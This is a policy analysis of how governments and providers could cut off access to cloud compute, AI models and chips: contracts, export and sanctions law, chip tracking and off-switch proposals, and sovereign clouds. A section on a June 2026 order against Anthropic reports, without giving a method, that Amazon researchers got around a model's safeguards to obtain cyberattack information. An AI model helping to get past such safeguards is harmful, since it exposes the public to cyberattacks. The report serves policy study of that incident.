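Blocking a customer's password does not stop the customer's work. Someone who has already signed in holds a token, a temporary digital pass that often stays valid for an hour or more unless the provider revokes it. Many customers also use their own keys to connect directly to their rented machines, without going through the provider's login page. A training run can continue with nobody logged in until it finishes or the provider shuts down the machines or disconnects them from the network.

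Providers can suspend a known account in minutes, because they already do this to customers that don't pay or whose machines send spam. But suspension affects everything under the account, which may include a company's payroll as well as its AI research, and separating the two takes longer.

The order of the steps matters as well. Training programs regularly save their progress in files called checkpoints, so a customer that gets its latest checkpoint out can continue elsewhere. Barnett's figure of about a terabyte for a leading open model gives an idea of how little time that takes. On a line that carries 10 gigabits per second:

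8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

A checkpoint from which training can resume is several times larger than the model, but transferring it out would take only an hour or two. A petabyte of training data would take nine days. A customer with an afternoon's warning could therefore save its model but not most of its training data. To keep the customer from saving the model, a provider has to block outgoing transfers before it gives any warning.

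The provider must then decide what to do with the customer's files. When an account closes normally, cloud companies commonly keep the data for one to three months so that the customer can collect it, then delete it. An asset freeze may forbid them to hand anything over. American companies must hold a listed party's property, such as prepaid credit, and report it to the Treasury within ten working days. It is less clear whether stored files count as such property, so a cautious provider will probably keep them, refuse access and wait for instructions. Backups stored elsewhere won't help if the customer encrypted them with keys that the provider manages, because the customer loses access to those keys along with the account.

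### What degrades and what keeps running

A supplier usually cannot stop software on a customer's own servers by withholding updates and support, but some products need regular contact with the supplier. Microsoft's Azure Local, which runs Microsoft's cloud software on a customer's own hardware, must connect to Microsoft at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, programs already running continue, but the customer cannot create new virtual machines. This 30-day limit matches the Swedish estimate that Desmarais reported, though the estimate may rest on something else. Providers also sell sovereign clouds that can run disconnected for longer.

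Losing software updates weakens security before it affects performance. Microsoft releases patches for newly found flaws every month, and attackers study the patches to learn what the flaws were. A ministry that stopped receiving patches would within weeks be running systems with publicly known flaws. It could protect the systems by disconnecting them from the internet, but many would then be useless for daily work.

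AI chips last longer than that without their maker's help. In 2024 Meta reported that faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training of its Llama 3 model roughly 200 times over 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Many such faults need only a restart, but even if each had ruined a chip, the loss would be about 8 per cent of the chips a year. At that rate, a data centre with no access to spares or Nvidia engineers would still have most of its compute after two years. Failures in cooling and networking equipment could shut it down sooner, but other companies make much of that equipment.

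### The Fable 5 order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off foreign users. Enough dates and times are public to trace the events almost hour by hour.

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials on Thursday that his researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and obtained information about cyberattacks. Officials then held calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. David Sacks, a White House adviser, later said that the administration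 had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Amodei maintained that the bypass was narrow.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived on Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Freifeld, citing a copy that Reuters saw, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend exports of both models to every destination and to all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick warned that the models could be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to Dawn, although lawyers doubted that export rules covered remote use at all. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a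 House committee that no other departments had reviewed the order or needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The lack of outside review helps explain how the government got from Jassy's warning to a signed letter in about a day.

A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model. Anthropic did not mention this deadline in either of its two public accounts, and it is unclear when the 90 minutes began. If they began with the letter, they would have ended at 6:51 p.m. Anthropic's public status notice went up at 8:50 p.m. (00:50 UTC), judging by the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic may have switched the models off before it posted the notice, or the deadline may have applied to the earlier request to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

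Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons: the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a provider of this kind typically knows a user's email address, internet address and answers on a registration form. The form does not ask for nationality. An internet address gives only a rough location, and a user can disguise it with a cheap commercial service. Even a perfect location check would not have identified foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a foreign engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

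Companies that resold the models had to act too. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) puts this notice about half an hour after Anthropic's own. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that Netlify, a web-hosting company further down the supply chain, reported failing requests at 08:25 UTC the next morning, some eleven hours after the letter, though the requests had probably been failing for much of the night.

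Restoring access to the models took longer than cutting it off. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a first group of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at over 100 companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services. Customers using it through AWS, Google or Microsoft waited longer. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The company maintained that the technique had exposed nothing special, because several less capable models found the same flaws in its tests.

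The public notice came only about three and a half hours after the letter, on a Friday evening, and the company had received no advance draft. It obeyed even though it disagreed with the order, had refused an informal request shortly before, and was losing the use of a three-day-old product. This is good evidence that an American provider will carry out a formal order, at least when the order is addressed to it by name and carries criminal penalties.

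The cutoff was very poorly targeted, and the targeting got worse at each step. The government said it was concerned about military intelligence users in a few hostile countries. The regulation that Commerce cited applies to a defined set of countries, as a Harvard Law Review essay points out, but the order covered every foreigner. The company then had to cut off every American as well. Anthropic already barred access from inside China, so nearly everyone who lost the models was someone the government had given no reason to worry about.

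Some of this was specific to the order. If Commerce had named one Chinese company, Anthropic could have searched its records for that company and closed the accounts it found, though it might have missed accounts under other names. The return of Mythos 5 also suggests that more precision was possible, given time. Officials and Anthropic agreed on a list of organisations that could have access, but it took them two weeks. Mythos had only a small group of vetted users to begin with, so a similar list would have been far harder to draw up for Fable, which had a mass market.

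The cutoff was also mild for customers. Anthropic's other models kept working, and thenote.app's summary, *Anthropic blocks all public access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, says that new requests went to older models. A reviewer in ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* complained that a promising software project had stopped because the older models were less accurate. No customer had a training run killed or months of data locked away, problems that an order to suspend rented chips would also have raised.

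The next such order might not go any better. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. But the commitments that Anthropic published on 30 June cover early government testing, information sharing, joint research and industry standards, not nationality checks. Unless the company has since built such a check, the same order would probably shut off the same people. Governments can avoid the problem by acting before a launch, because admitting a hundred approved customers is much easier than finding the barred ones among millions. Officials asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

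### Why a foreign-owned data centre is harder

Anthropic could act within hours because the weights of a hosted model, the numbers that make it up, never leave the provider's servers (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The company needed help abroad only from a few resellers, which had strong reasons to cooperate.

An American supplier has no comparable control over a data centre that a foreign company owns. Nvidia and the server maker Aivres may have no working login to the machines that INF Tech rents from Indosat. Indosat's staff control the administrator accounts, the network and the power, and INF Tech has its own copy of whatever it is training. Even if Nvidia and Aivres obeyed an American order immediately, INF Tech might not notice for months.

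Oracle's site in Batam falls between these two cases. Oracle can manage its chips there remotely, so its engineers in the United States could suspend a customer in Batam almost as easily as one in Texas. The local landlord would only have to leave the power supply and access to the building unchanged.

A Gulf campus is difficult in a different way, because the American company there may be the tenant. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, Washington can forbid OpenAI to use them or to offer its models there. But G42 would then have many idle chips, and nothing on the machines themselves would prevent it from running an openly available model or renting them to someone else.

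### Chips that report their location

Several American lawmakers and researchers want to build into chips some of the control that a supplier loses when it sells them. The more modest proposal is for chips to report their location.

The usual method relies on the speed of light. A reference server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key from the factory and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the signed reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than:

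5 ms × 200 km/ms ÷ 2 = 500 km

A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not reply in under 26 milliseconds. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer. The method is less useful over short distances. Johor is across a narrow strait from Singapore, so the difference in travel time is smaller than the ordinary variation in network delay.

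Nvidia has a similar product, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a tool for monitoring a customer's chips across several sites. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that the software measures communication delays and uses security features already built into the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that customers choose whether to install it. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia decided a year later to make tracking mandatory for certain foreign clients.

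Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Under the terms summarised in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, advanced chips would, within 180 days, need location verification before being exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The Commerce Department would have a year to study further methods, including protection against tampering and checks on what a chip is running, and could require some of them within two years after that. Chipmakers would also have to report possible diversions, according to Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version, and by July the bill was due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to an article on the *Tech* (2026) page of Senator Banks's office. In mid-November senators were still considering whether to include it.

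A company could satisfy the draft's location requirement through site inspections, a written assurance or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Only the chip signals would give the government prompt information in a crisis.

For a cutoff, the greater weakness of location checks is that a chip's location doesn't identify its user. The checks would help catch a smuggler who moves servers from Malaysia to China, but they wouldn't flag INF Tech's arrangement, because the chips are in Indonesia, where Indosat says they are.

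### Chips that need a renewed licence

The stronger proposal is a chip that stops working unless somebody keeps authorising it. In 2024 Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described a version called offline licensing. The chip would carry a counter and the means to check a digital signature. Each licence would allow a set amount of computing, after which the chip would need a new one. A government could disable the chip by withholding the next licence, without sending any signal to the building.

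The delay would depend on how long each licence lasts. If licences covered 30 days of use and a crisis came at a random moment, refusing to renew them would stop the chips after 15 days on average. Daily licences would work faster, but a fault in the licensing system could cut off every honest customer within a day. Each licence would also apply to a chip rather than a customer, so withholding all of Indosat's licences would cut off every customer using those chips, while withholding only some would let Indosat move INF Tech's work to other chips.

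No leading AI chip is known to have such a control. Nvidia sells software that divides a graphics chip among several virtual machines, and performance drops if the software's licence expires, but an owner can run the chip without that software. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, plans to go further in 2027. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that he would propose licences to operate advanced chips, which the system would verify before a chip could connect.

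Nvidia has publicly opposed built-in off switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hidden control in a chip is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. He compared it with the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found flaws. He accepted tools that customers install knowingly, such as software for finding a lost phone. Nvidia also says that its fleet software has no remote "kill switch", according to the trading site MEXC. The company also has a commercial motive for opposing off switches. Days before Reber wrote, Chinese regulators had summoned it to explain suspected back doors in a chip it sold in China.

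The security objection is strong against an off switch, since whoever stole the signing key could hold thousands of data centres to ransom. It is weaker against location reports. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that these would also create vulnerabilities. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that chips already transmit data on temperature and power use, so adding location would require little technical change. The industry's doubts about feasibility look weaker still. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's own representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. He wants the bill to pass and they put nothing in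 writing, but Nvidia's products support his account.

None of this does much about chips already in use. The bill's requirement applies when a chip is exported or changes hands, so it doesn't cover a chip that stays where it is with the same owner. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that engineers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s. Older chips could therefore report their location if their owners agreed, but an owner that wants to hide them can leave the software out or block its connection. An off switch would be even harder to add. Nvidia could write it into the firmware, the basic software inside the chip, but the owner decides whether to install an update and could keep the old version for years.

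Nvidia could make such updates a condition of buying more chips, but that, like the threat behind the November rule, would influence only owners that are still expanding. The switch would be easiest to introduce in data centres run by American providers such as Oracle, which would probably install the updates without much argument. But it would also add the least there, because Oracle can already suspend a customer from its own control room.

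## Contracts and continuity arrangements

A cloud provider that closes an account on a government's order usually doesn't breach its contract, because its standard terms allow for such orders. Large customers can negotiate better terms. Since 2025, the American providers have offered European governments pledges and special products that are supposed to keep services running through a cutoff.

### What the standard terms allow

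Amazon's public customer agreement for its cloud business, last updated in June, lets AWS suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer's use could expose AWS or anyone else to liability (AWS 2026). AWS has to give notice, but an email is enough and takes effect when AWS sends it. AWS can also end the contract immediately "in order to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities". Because this covers "requests", AWS doesn't need a binding order, and a telephone call from an official would be enough. AWS can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice.

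OpenAI's terms allow suspension "if we are required to do so by law", according to ConductAtlas' *AWS Acceptable Use Policy*, a page that compares such clauses. This clause is narrower than Amazon's, but OpenAI may also suspend a user whenever it decides, in its sole discretion, that doing so is necessary to prevent harm.

After an ordinary termination, AWS leaves the customer's files in place for 30 days and lets the customer retrieve them. The customer has no contractual right to this when AWS ends the contract to comply with the law or a government's request, which is when customers most need time to move their data.

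Another clause partly closes a gap in export-control law. Under BIS's 2009 view of hosting, a company on the Entity List could lawfully keep its cloud account. But AWS's customers warrant that neither they nor their owners are on any government's list of restricted parties, including the Entity List, which the agreement names. A customer that BIS lists later is arguably in breach from that day, and AWS can act on this whether or not the law requires it to. Both sides also agree to follow the sanctions and export rules that apply to a US company. This commitment covers customers that sign with an AWS subsidiary in Malaysia or Europe, even though most US sanctions programmes would not bind that subsidiary directly.

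### Why an order overrides a promise

A sanctions order would prevail even over a contract with none of these clauses. Executive orders under IEEPA normally apply despite any contract signed earlier, and the statute protects from lawsuits anyone who complies in good faith. EU asset-freeze regulations contain a similar protection. Courts in other countries need not follow the American statute, but many legal systems excuse a company from a contractual duty that has become illegal in the place where the company must perform it.

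Most contracts reach the same result through a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. AWS's version covers embargoes and "acts or orders of government". An English shipping case suggests that a provider would not have to find another way to serve the customer, for instance through a European partner. In 2018 the US sanctioned the parent company of one of the shipowner MUR's customers, which made it hard for the customer to pay in dollars, as the contract required. The customer offered euros instead, but the UK Supreme Court held in 2024 that MUR could refuse them and still rely on its force majeure clause.

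Customers would still have some claims. A customer that has paid in advance could ask for a refund, unless an asset freeze blocks it. A customer could also argue that the provider cut off more than the order covered, or ask a local court to make the provider restore service. Damages would usually be small. AWS accepts no liability for lost profits, the value of the customer's files or the service being unavailable, and it caps other claims at the previous 12 months' fees. For customers in the EU, these limits do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but obeying a binding order would be hard to describe as either. A customer of AWS's Malaysian subsidiary would have to bring its claim in confidential arbitration in Singapore, which would probably outlast the crisis.

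### Microsoft's pledge and the International Criminal Court

On 30 April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that if any government ordered the company to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure", in court if necessary. Chan (2025), in *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*, reports that Smith called such an order unlikely but said that customers, including governments, were worried about one. Smith also promised to put a clause to that effect in European contracts, according to the BBC's *Should Europe wean itself off US tech?*

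The pledge has some value because Microsoft has the standing and money to sue and has sued earlier administrations, whereas a foreign ministry might struggle to bring a case in an American court. But Microsoft would have to obey an order while the case ran unless a judge suspended it early, as judges did for WeChat and TikTok. The pledge also covers orders to halt operations in Europe but not sanctions listings, which name a person or an organisation. Microsoft was already dealing with such a listing when Smith spoke.

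The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. President Trump responded with a sanctions order in February 2025, and the Treasury added the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, to its sanctions list. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. The ICC went on hearing cases, so heise online's *Criminal Court* probably overstated the effect when it described the court as virtually paralysed.

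In a statement of 28 May, Microsoft (2025) said that it had been in contact with the ICC since February, throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the "sanctioned official", and that it had at no point stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Smith repeated the denial to journalists. The denial covered only the court as an institution and left open who had disconnected Khan, and why. The British government nevertheless told Parliament in July that it would be inappropriate to comment because Microsoft had "strongly denied" blocking the account (Parallel Parliament, *Microsoft*, 2025).

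On 10 February 2026, Hugh Milward, Microsoft's vice-president of corporate affairs in the UK, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that it was "the ICC's decision to terminate and respond to that sanction, not Microsoft's" (*UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). Martin Wrigley, a visiting member from another committee, objected that Khan was unlikely to have stopped using his own account and that Microsoft had had to follow the sanction. "We did," Milward replied, adding that the ICC can switch its own users on and off, just as Parliament's digital service can.

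Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, according to *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026). The correction followed press reports that the company had warned the ICC to cut Khan off or lose its service entirely. The published transcript carries no correction. The committee's list of publications (Business and Trade Committee, *All publications*) shows no letter with Microsoft in its title between February and July 2026, though one entry of 22 April is titled only "Letter". It is therefore unclear exactly which statements Microsoft withdrew.

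If the press reports are right, somebody at the ICC may well have switched off the account, but under a threat that left little choice. This method is efficient for a government imposing sanctions. The customer did the targeting itself, and one man lost his email, whereas the Fable order cut off a model's users worldwide. The method works only if the institution values its service more than it values the person. A ministry might disconnect one official to save its network, but ByteDance would not disconnect its own AI laboratory. The case also did not test Microsoft's pledge, since nobody had ordered the company to stop operating in Europe. Washington could sanction a ministry's officials a few at a time without triggering the pledge.

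By September 2026 the ICC had stopped using Microsoft's software in preparation for further sanctions, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), although Russian reports say Microsoft ended the relationship. Turning to European suppliers did not fully protect the court. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court for fear of American sanctions. Washington had not yet sanctioned the court as an institution.

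That step came on 9 October 2026. Quell (2026) reports in *‘Piece by piece’* that the sanctions bar the ICC from American financial services and technology companies, and that American businesses have six months to wind down their dealings with it. In its *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026), the Coalition for the International Criminal Court says that certain services are exempt, but warns that European technology companies serving the court risk sanctions themselves. Reboul (2026) urges the European Commission in *The Clock Is Ticking* to activate the EU's Blocking Statute before the temporary US licence expires. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the foreign sanctions it lists, and the Dutch foreign minister has called it the "nuclear option".

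A six-month wind-down lets American suppliers avoid an abrupt break and still isolates the court eventually. It would not stop a training run, because the customer could finish the run and copy the results in that time.

### Sovereign clouds

The providers' main product for worried governments is the sovereign cloud. Chavez judges that no sovereign cloud design can stop a cutoff, because a sanctions order overrides any contract. He thinks these designs can slow a cutoff, make it harder to hide and give a local partner grounds to challenge it. The length of the delay depends on who could keep the machines running after the American company complied with the order.

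Providers often advertise encryption keys that the customer or a local partner holds. Google told the BBC that its German partner T-Systems controls the encryption of clients' data, which gives customers "a technical veto over their data". The veto prevents Google from reading the files or handing readable copies to the US government, but Google could still turn off the servers. In a cutoff, the administrators' credentials and the keys that authenticate software updates matter more than the encryption keys.

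Microsoft's plan includes a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if the company were forced to stop. The partners would also need engineers who know how to build the code, install it across many data centres and repair it. These engineers would be harder to get than the code, because Microsoft employs most of them. Smith said the arrangements would start if Microsoft was losing in court, but by then an order might already forbid it to help. American export controls can also cover American software stored abroad. The copy would be much more useful if the partners could open it without Microsoft's permission and had practised running it.

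SAP, Europe's largest software company, went further in November 2025 by agreeing with Microsoft to keep Microsoft's services running for government clients of its Delos Cloud in emergencies, including government sanctions (Bloomberg Law, *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown*, 2025). Delos is a German subsidiary of SAP with its own staff, so its operators would keep working after an order, and most US sanctions would not bind them directly. But they would stop receiving Microsoft's updates. SAP also has a large American business that the US government could threaten. ProcoliX gave up its customer even though it had much less to lose in the United States.

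AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. EU residents operate it, and AWS is gradually restricting those jobs to EU citizens. Chavez notes that its governance is separate from Amazon's other regions. Amazon has promised its European staff access to a copy of the source code. But Amazon owns the German companies that run the service, and the owner of a German limited company can normally give its managers binding instructions unless these would break the law. The managers could therefore resist an order from Amazon's headquarters only if they had grounds under European law.

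Google's air-gapped cloud is the strongest design against a cutoff. It runs on machines at the customer's site with no connection to Google or the internet, and the customer or a contractor operates it. Being offline also makes it less dangerous to miss security updates. But the customer must commit to a fixed set of machines and cannot rent a thousand more chips for a month, so a government that buys such a system has largely stopped renting compute.

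| Arrangement | Who holds the encryption keys | Who employs the operators | How long without the American supplier | Known public test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's European cloud, with code in Switzerland | Microsoft or the customer | Microsoft | Unclear, since partners would first have to take over | None |
| Delos Cloud | Delos or the customer | SAP's subsidiary | Until missing updates make it unsafe | None |
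| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS or the customer | Amazon's German companies | The same, perhaps longer if staff can repair the code | None |
| Google with T-Systems | T-Systems | Google and T-Systems | Little, if Google turns off the servers | None |
| Google's air-gapped cloud | The customer | The customer or a contractor | Probably longest | Runs offline daily, but not known to have gone long without updates |

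Milward told the committee that Microsoft's Azure Local can run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload". Few, if any, public claims are more precise. A useful test would cut off a working ministry from updates, licences and the supplier's engineers for several months. No provider appears to have published the results of such a test.

Partner-run clouds work commercially. In Beijing, AWS customers sign contracts with a Chinese company, Sinnet, which requires a business licence or government identity document. Sinnet therefore knows more about its customers than Anthropic knew about Fable's users. But its years of operation are weak evidence of how it would fare in a cutoff, because it has had Amazon's technology throughout.

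All these products mainly protect ordinary government work, such as email, records and payments. They would not supply enough chips to train a frontier model. Even a European-owned service may depend on American chips, software and AI models, as Chavez points out. A proposed EU law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would address only some of that dependence.

### Contracts and promises that rule out a cutoff

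Israel has tried to rule out a cutoff by contract. In 2021 it awarded Google and Amazon a cloud contract called Nimbus, worth about $1.2 billion, to serve its ministries and armed forces from data centres in Israel. The full text is not public. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, partly from leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, that the companies had agreed not to restrict the government's use of their services, even if that use broke their usual terms, and would face financial penalties if they did. The outlets also reported that if a foreign court ordered a company to hand over Israeli data and not disclose it, the company would secretly alert Israel by paying it a sum that matched the foreign country's telephone code. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations.

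Microsoft's dealings with Israel show why a government might want such terms. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said in an update on its review that its standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*, and examined its own business records without opening the customer's files. It found evidence supporting parts of the report, and in September it disabled some of the unit's services. Under the reported Nimbus terms, Google or Amazon would have risked penalties for doing the same.

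Nimbus would probably change little if Washington issued a formal order. An Israeli court might still impose the penalties, but Google and Amazon would choose a fine in Israel over prosecution at home. The contract would matter more if Washington only made a request. AWS's standard terms let it drop a customer at an official's request, and Nimbus seems to remove that option. Washington would then have to issue an order, which could be challenged in court. Other governments could ask for the same protection, and a provider would give up little by agreeing.

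Chavez argues that only the US government can give customers the assurance they really want, by limiting its own power. It did this for satellite navigation when it stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 and committed in 2007 to building future satellites without the ability to do so. The United Arab Emirates has a weaker assurance about chips. The Trump administration has promised it continued access as long as it keeps to agreed security terms, and officials called the promise "ironclad" this spring. The promise helps G42 plan its campus in Abu Dhabi, but it is not a law, so this administration or the next could withdraw it and cut off supply.

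### Long reservations

Companies that train large models usually reserve thousands of chips for years and often pay whether or not they use them. Providers borrow against these contracts to buy the chips. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, had $55 billion of unfilled orders in the third quarter of 2025, its vice-president of strategy told the Business and Trade Committee.

ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwell chips give an idea of what is at stake. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour:

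36,000 × 8,760 hours × $3 ≈ $0.95 billion a year, or $4.7 billion over five years

A provider that had to break such a contract would lose the customer but keep the chips, so its loss would depend on how soon it found another tenant. If the chips stood idle for three months, it would lose about $240 million. CoreWeave's executive told the committee that people in the industry had called demand "violent". In such a market, evicting even a very large customer might cost the provider little. If demand were weak, a regional company that had borrowed heavily to serve one Chinese customer could default on its loans, so it would have a strong reason to delay or to interpret the order narrowly.

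Such a company might also find it harder to defend itself in court than AWS would. A Malaysian operator that evicted ByteDance because of the November rule would be doing so to protect its supply of new chips, and a Malaysian judge or an arbitrator might not accept that American law had made the contract illegal to perform in Malaysia. The operator would then need a clause that lets it end the contract when export rules change. Recent contracts probably contain one, because lawyers had expected such a rule for some time. An operator with an older contract that lacks one might have to weigh the damages it would owe ByteDance against the value of the chips it still hoped to buy.

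## Host-country law and physical possession of the chips

A provider whose contract lets it evict a customer may still break the law by doing so, because the host country can forbid a cutoff that another government has ordered. The host can fine the provider, let the customer sue it, or send officials to the site to run the machines without the provider. In the Megaspeed case, Malaysia and the United States wanted much the same thing. The outcome is less certain when two governments give a provider opposite orders.

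### The EU Blocking Statute

The EU adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996 to counter American sanctions that reached European companies. The statute bans compliance with the foreign laws listed in its annex and lets people and companies in the EU claim damages (Duval, 2026, *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump*). Under European Commission guidance, it applies to subsidiaries that American companies incorporate in the EU, but not to their branches. The German managers of AWS's European Sovereign Cloud could therefore cite the statute as grounds for refusing an instruction from Amazon's headquarters.

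The EU's blocking statute would not help a European customer cut off from American compute today, because its annex covers only American measures on Cuba and Iran. The Commission can add other measures without a positive vote from the member states or the European Parliament, though both have time to object. Its last addition, in 2018, took effect about two months after the decision. A cutoff takes effect in hours, so the statute would help only if the Commission had listed the American measure in advance.

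The Commission has been reluctant to use the statute even with months of warning. EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026) reports that a month after the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort, and the Commission said it had no date in mind for using it. If the 2018 timetable is a guide, the Commission would have to decide by early February to have the statute in force when the American wind-down period ends in April.

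Duval argues that the statute could work better for the court than it did for trade with Iran, because a firm that supplies electricity or catering in The Hague has far less to lose in the United States than a large bank. This is plausible for caterers but less convincing for technology companies, since most of them depend on American software or chips even if they have no American customers, and ProcoliX has already dropped the court.

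### Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland

The leading case on the statute is between Bank Melli Iran, a state-owned bank with a branch in Germany, and Telekom Deutschland, which supplied its telephone and data services. Telekom's parent company earned about half its turnover in the United States. In 2018 the United States restored its sanctions on Iran and threatened foreign companies that dealt with the bank. Telekom then ended all the bank's contracts early, without giving reasons or asking the Commission for permission to comply with the American sanctions. The Commission can grant that permission if refusing to comply would seriously harm the company.

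The bank sued. A German court ordered Telekom to keep serving it until the ordinary notice period ran out, but accepted that Telekom could stop after that. The bank appealed to a higher court in Hamburg, which put several questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court of Justice answered in December 2021, and its press office summarised the ruling in *The prohibition imposed by EU law on complying with secondary sanctions* (2021).

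The Luxembourg judges held that the statute applies even if no American official has ordered the company to act, because the threat of penalties has the same effect as an order. A company may still end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American law, it has to prove that it had another motive. If it fails, a German court can treat the termination as void, unless the company's resulting losses would be disproportionate. The judges told the Hamburg court to weigh the purpose of the statute against the likely size of Telekom's losses in the United States. The Hamburg court could also count Telekom's failure to ask for permission against it.

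The ruling made it harder for a provider to comply quietly with a cutoff order, because if the order were public, the provider could hardly claim to have dropped the customer for another reason. But the exception for disproportionate loss helps companies with large American businesses most, and those companies rent out most of the compute. The case also took more than three years from Telekom's letters to the ruling, which sent the dispute back to Hamburg. A customer in a crisis would need an interim order from a local judge within days.

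### China's laws against foreign sanctions

China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids any organisation or person from carrying out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or companies. A Chinese company that loses a service because of such measures can sue the provider in a Chinese court to have the service restored and for damages. The government can also list people and companies that took part, freeze their property in China and ban others from dealing with them.

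A separate set of Commerce Ministry rules, also from 2021, covers foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries. If Washington told Alibaba to drop an Iranian cloud customer, for example, the ministry could forbid Alibaba to obey. Like the EU, China lets a company apply for an exemption, and it can warn or fine a company that obeys the foreign law without one.

Beijing has punished companies for doing what American law requires. In February 2025 it put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, on its list of unreliable entities after investigating whether the company had shunned cotton from Xinjiang. American law bars almost all imports made with that cotton.

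For a data centre in Malaysia, the danger depends mostly on what its operator owns or sells in China. A local company with no Chinese assets could probably ignore a judgment from a Chinese court. DayOne would find that harder, since it began as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company, and ByteDance is its largest customer. Nvidia and Microsoft also have staff and sales in China that the Chinese government could restrict.

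### How a provider weighs the penalties

| Rule | What it punishes | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|
| US sanctions | Serving a listed customer | Civil penalty of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater; up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations |
| US export controls | Supplying or servicing chips without a required licence | Much the same, plus loss of future chips |
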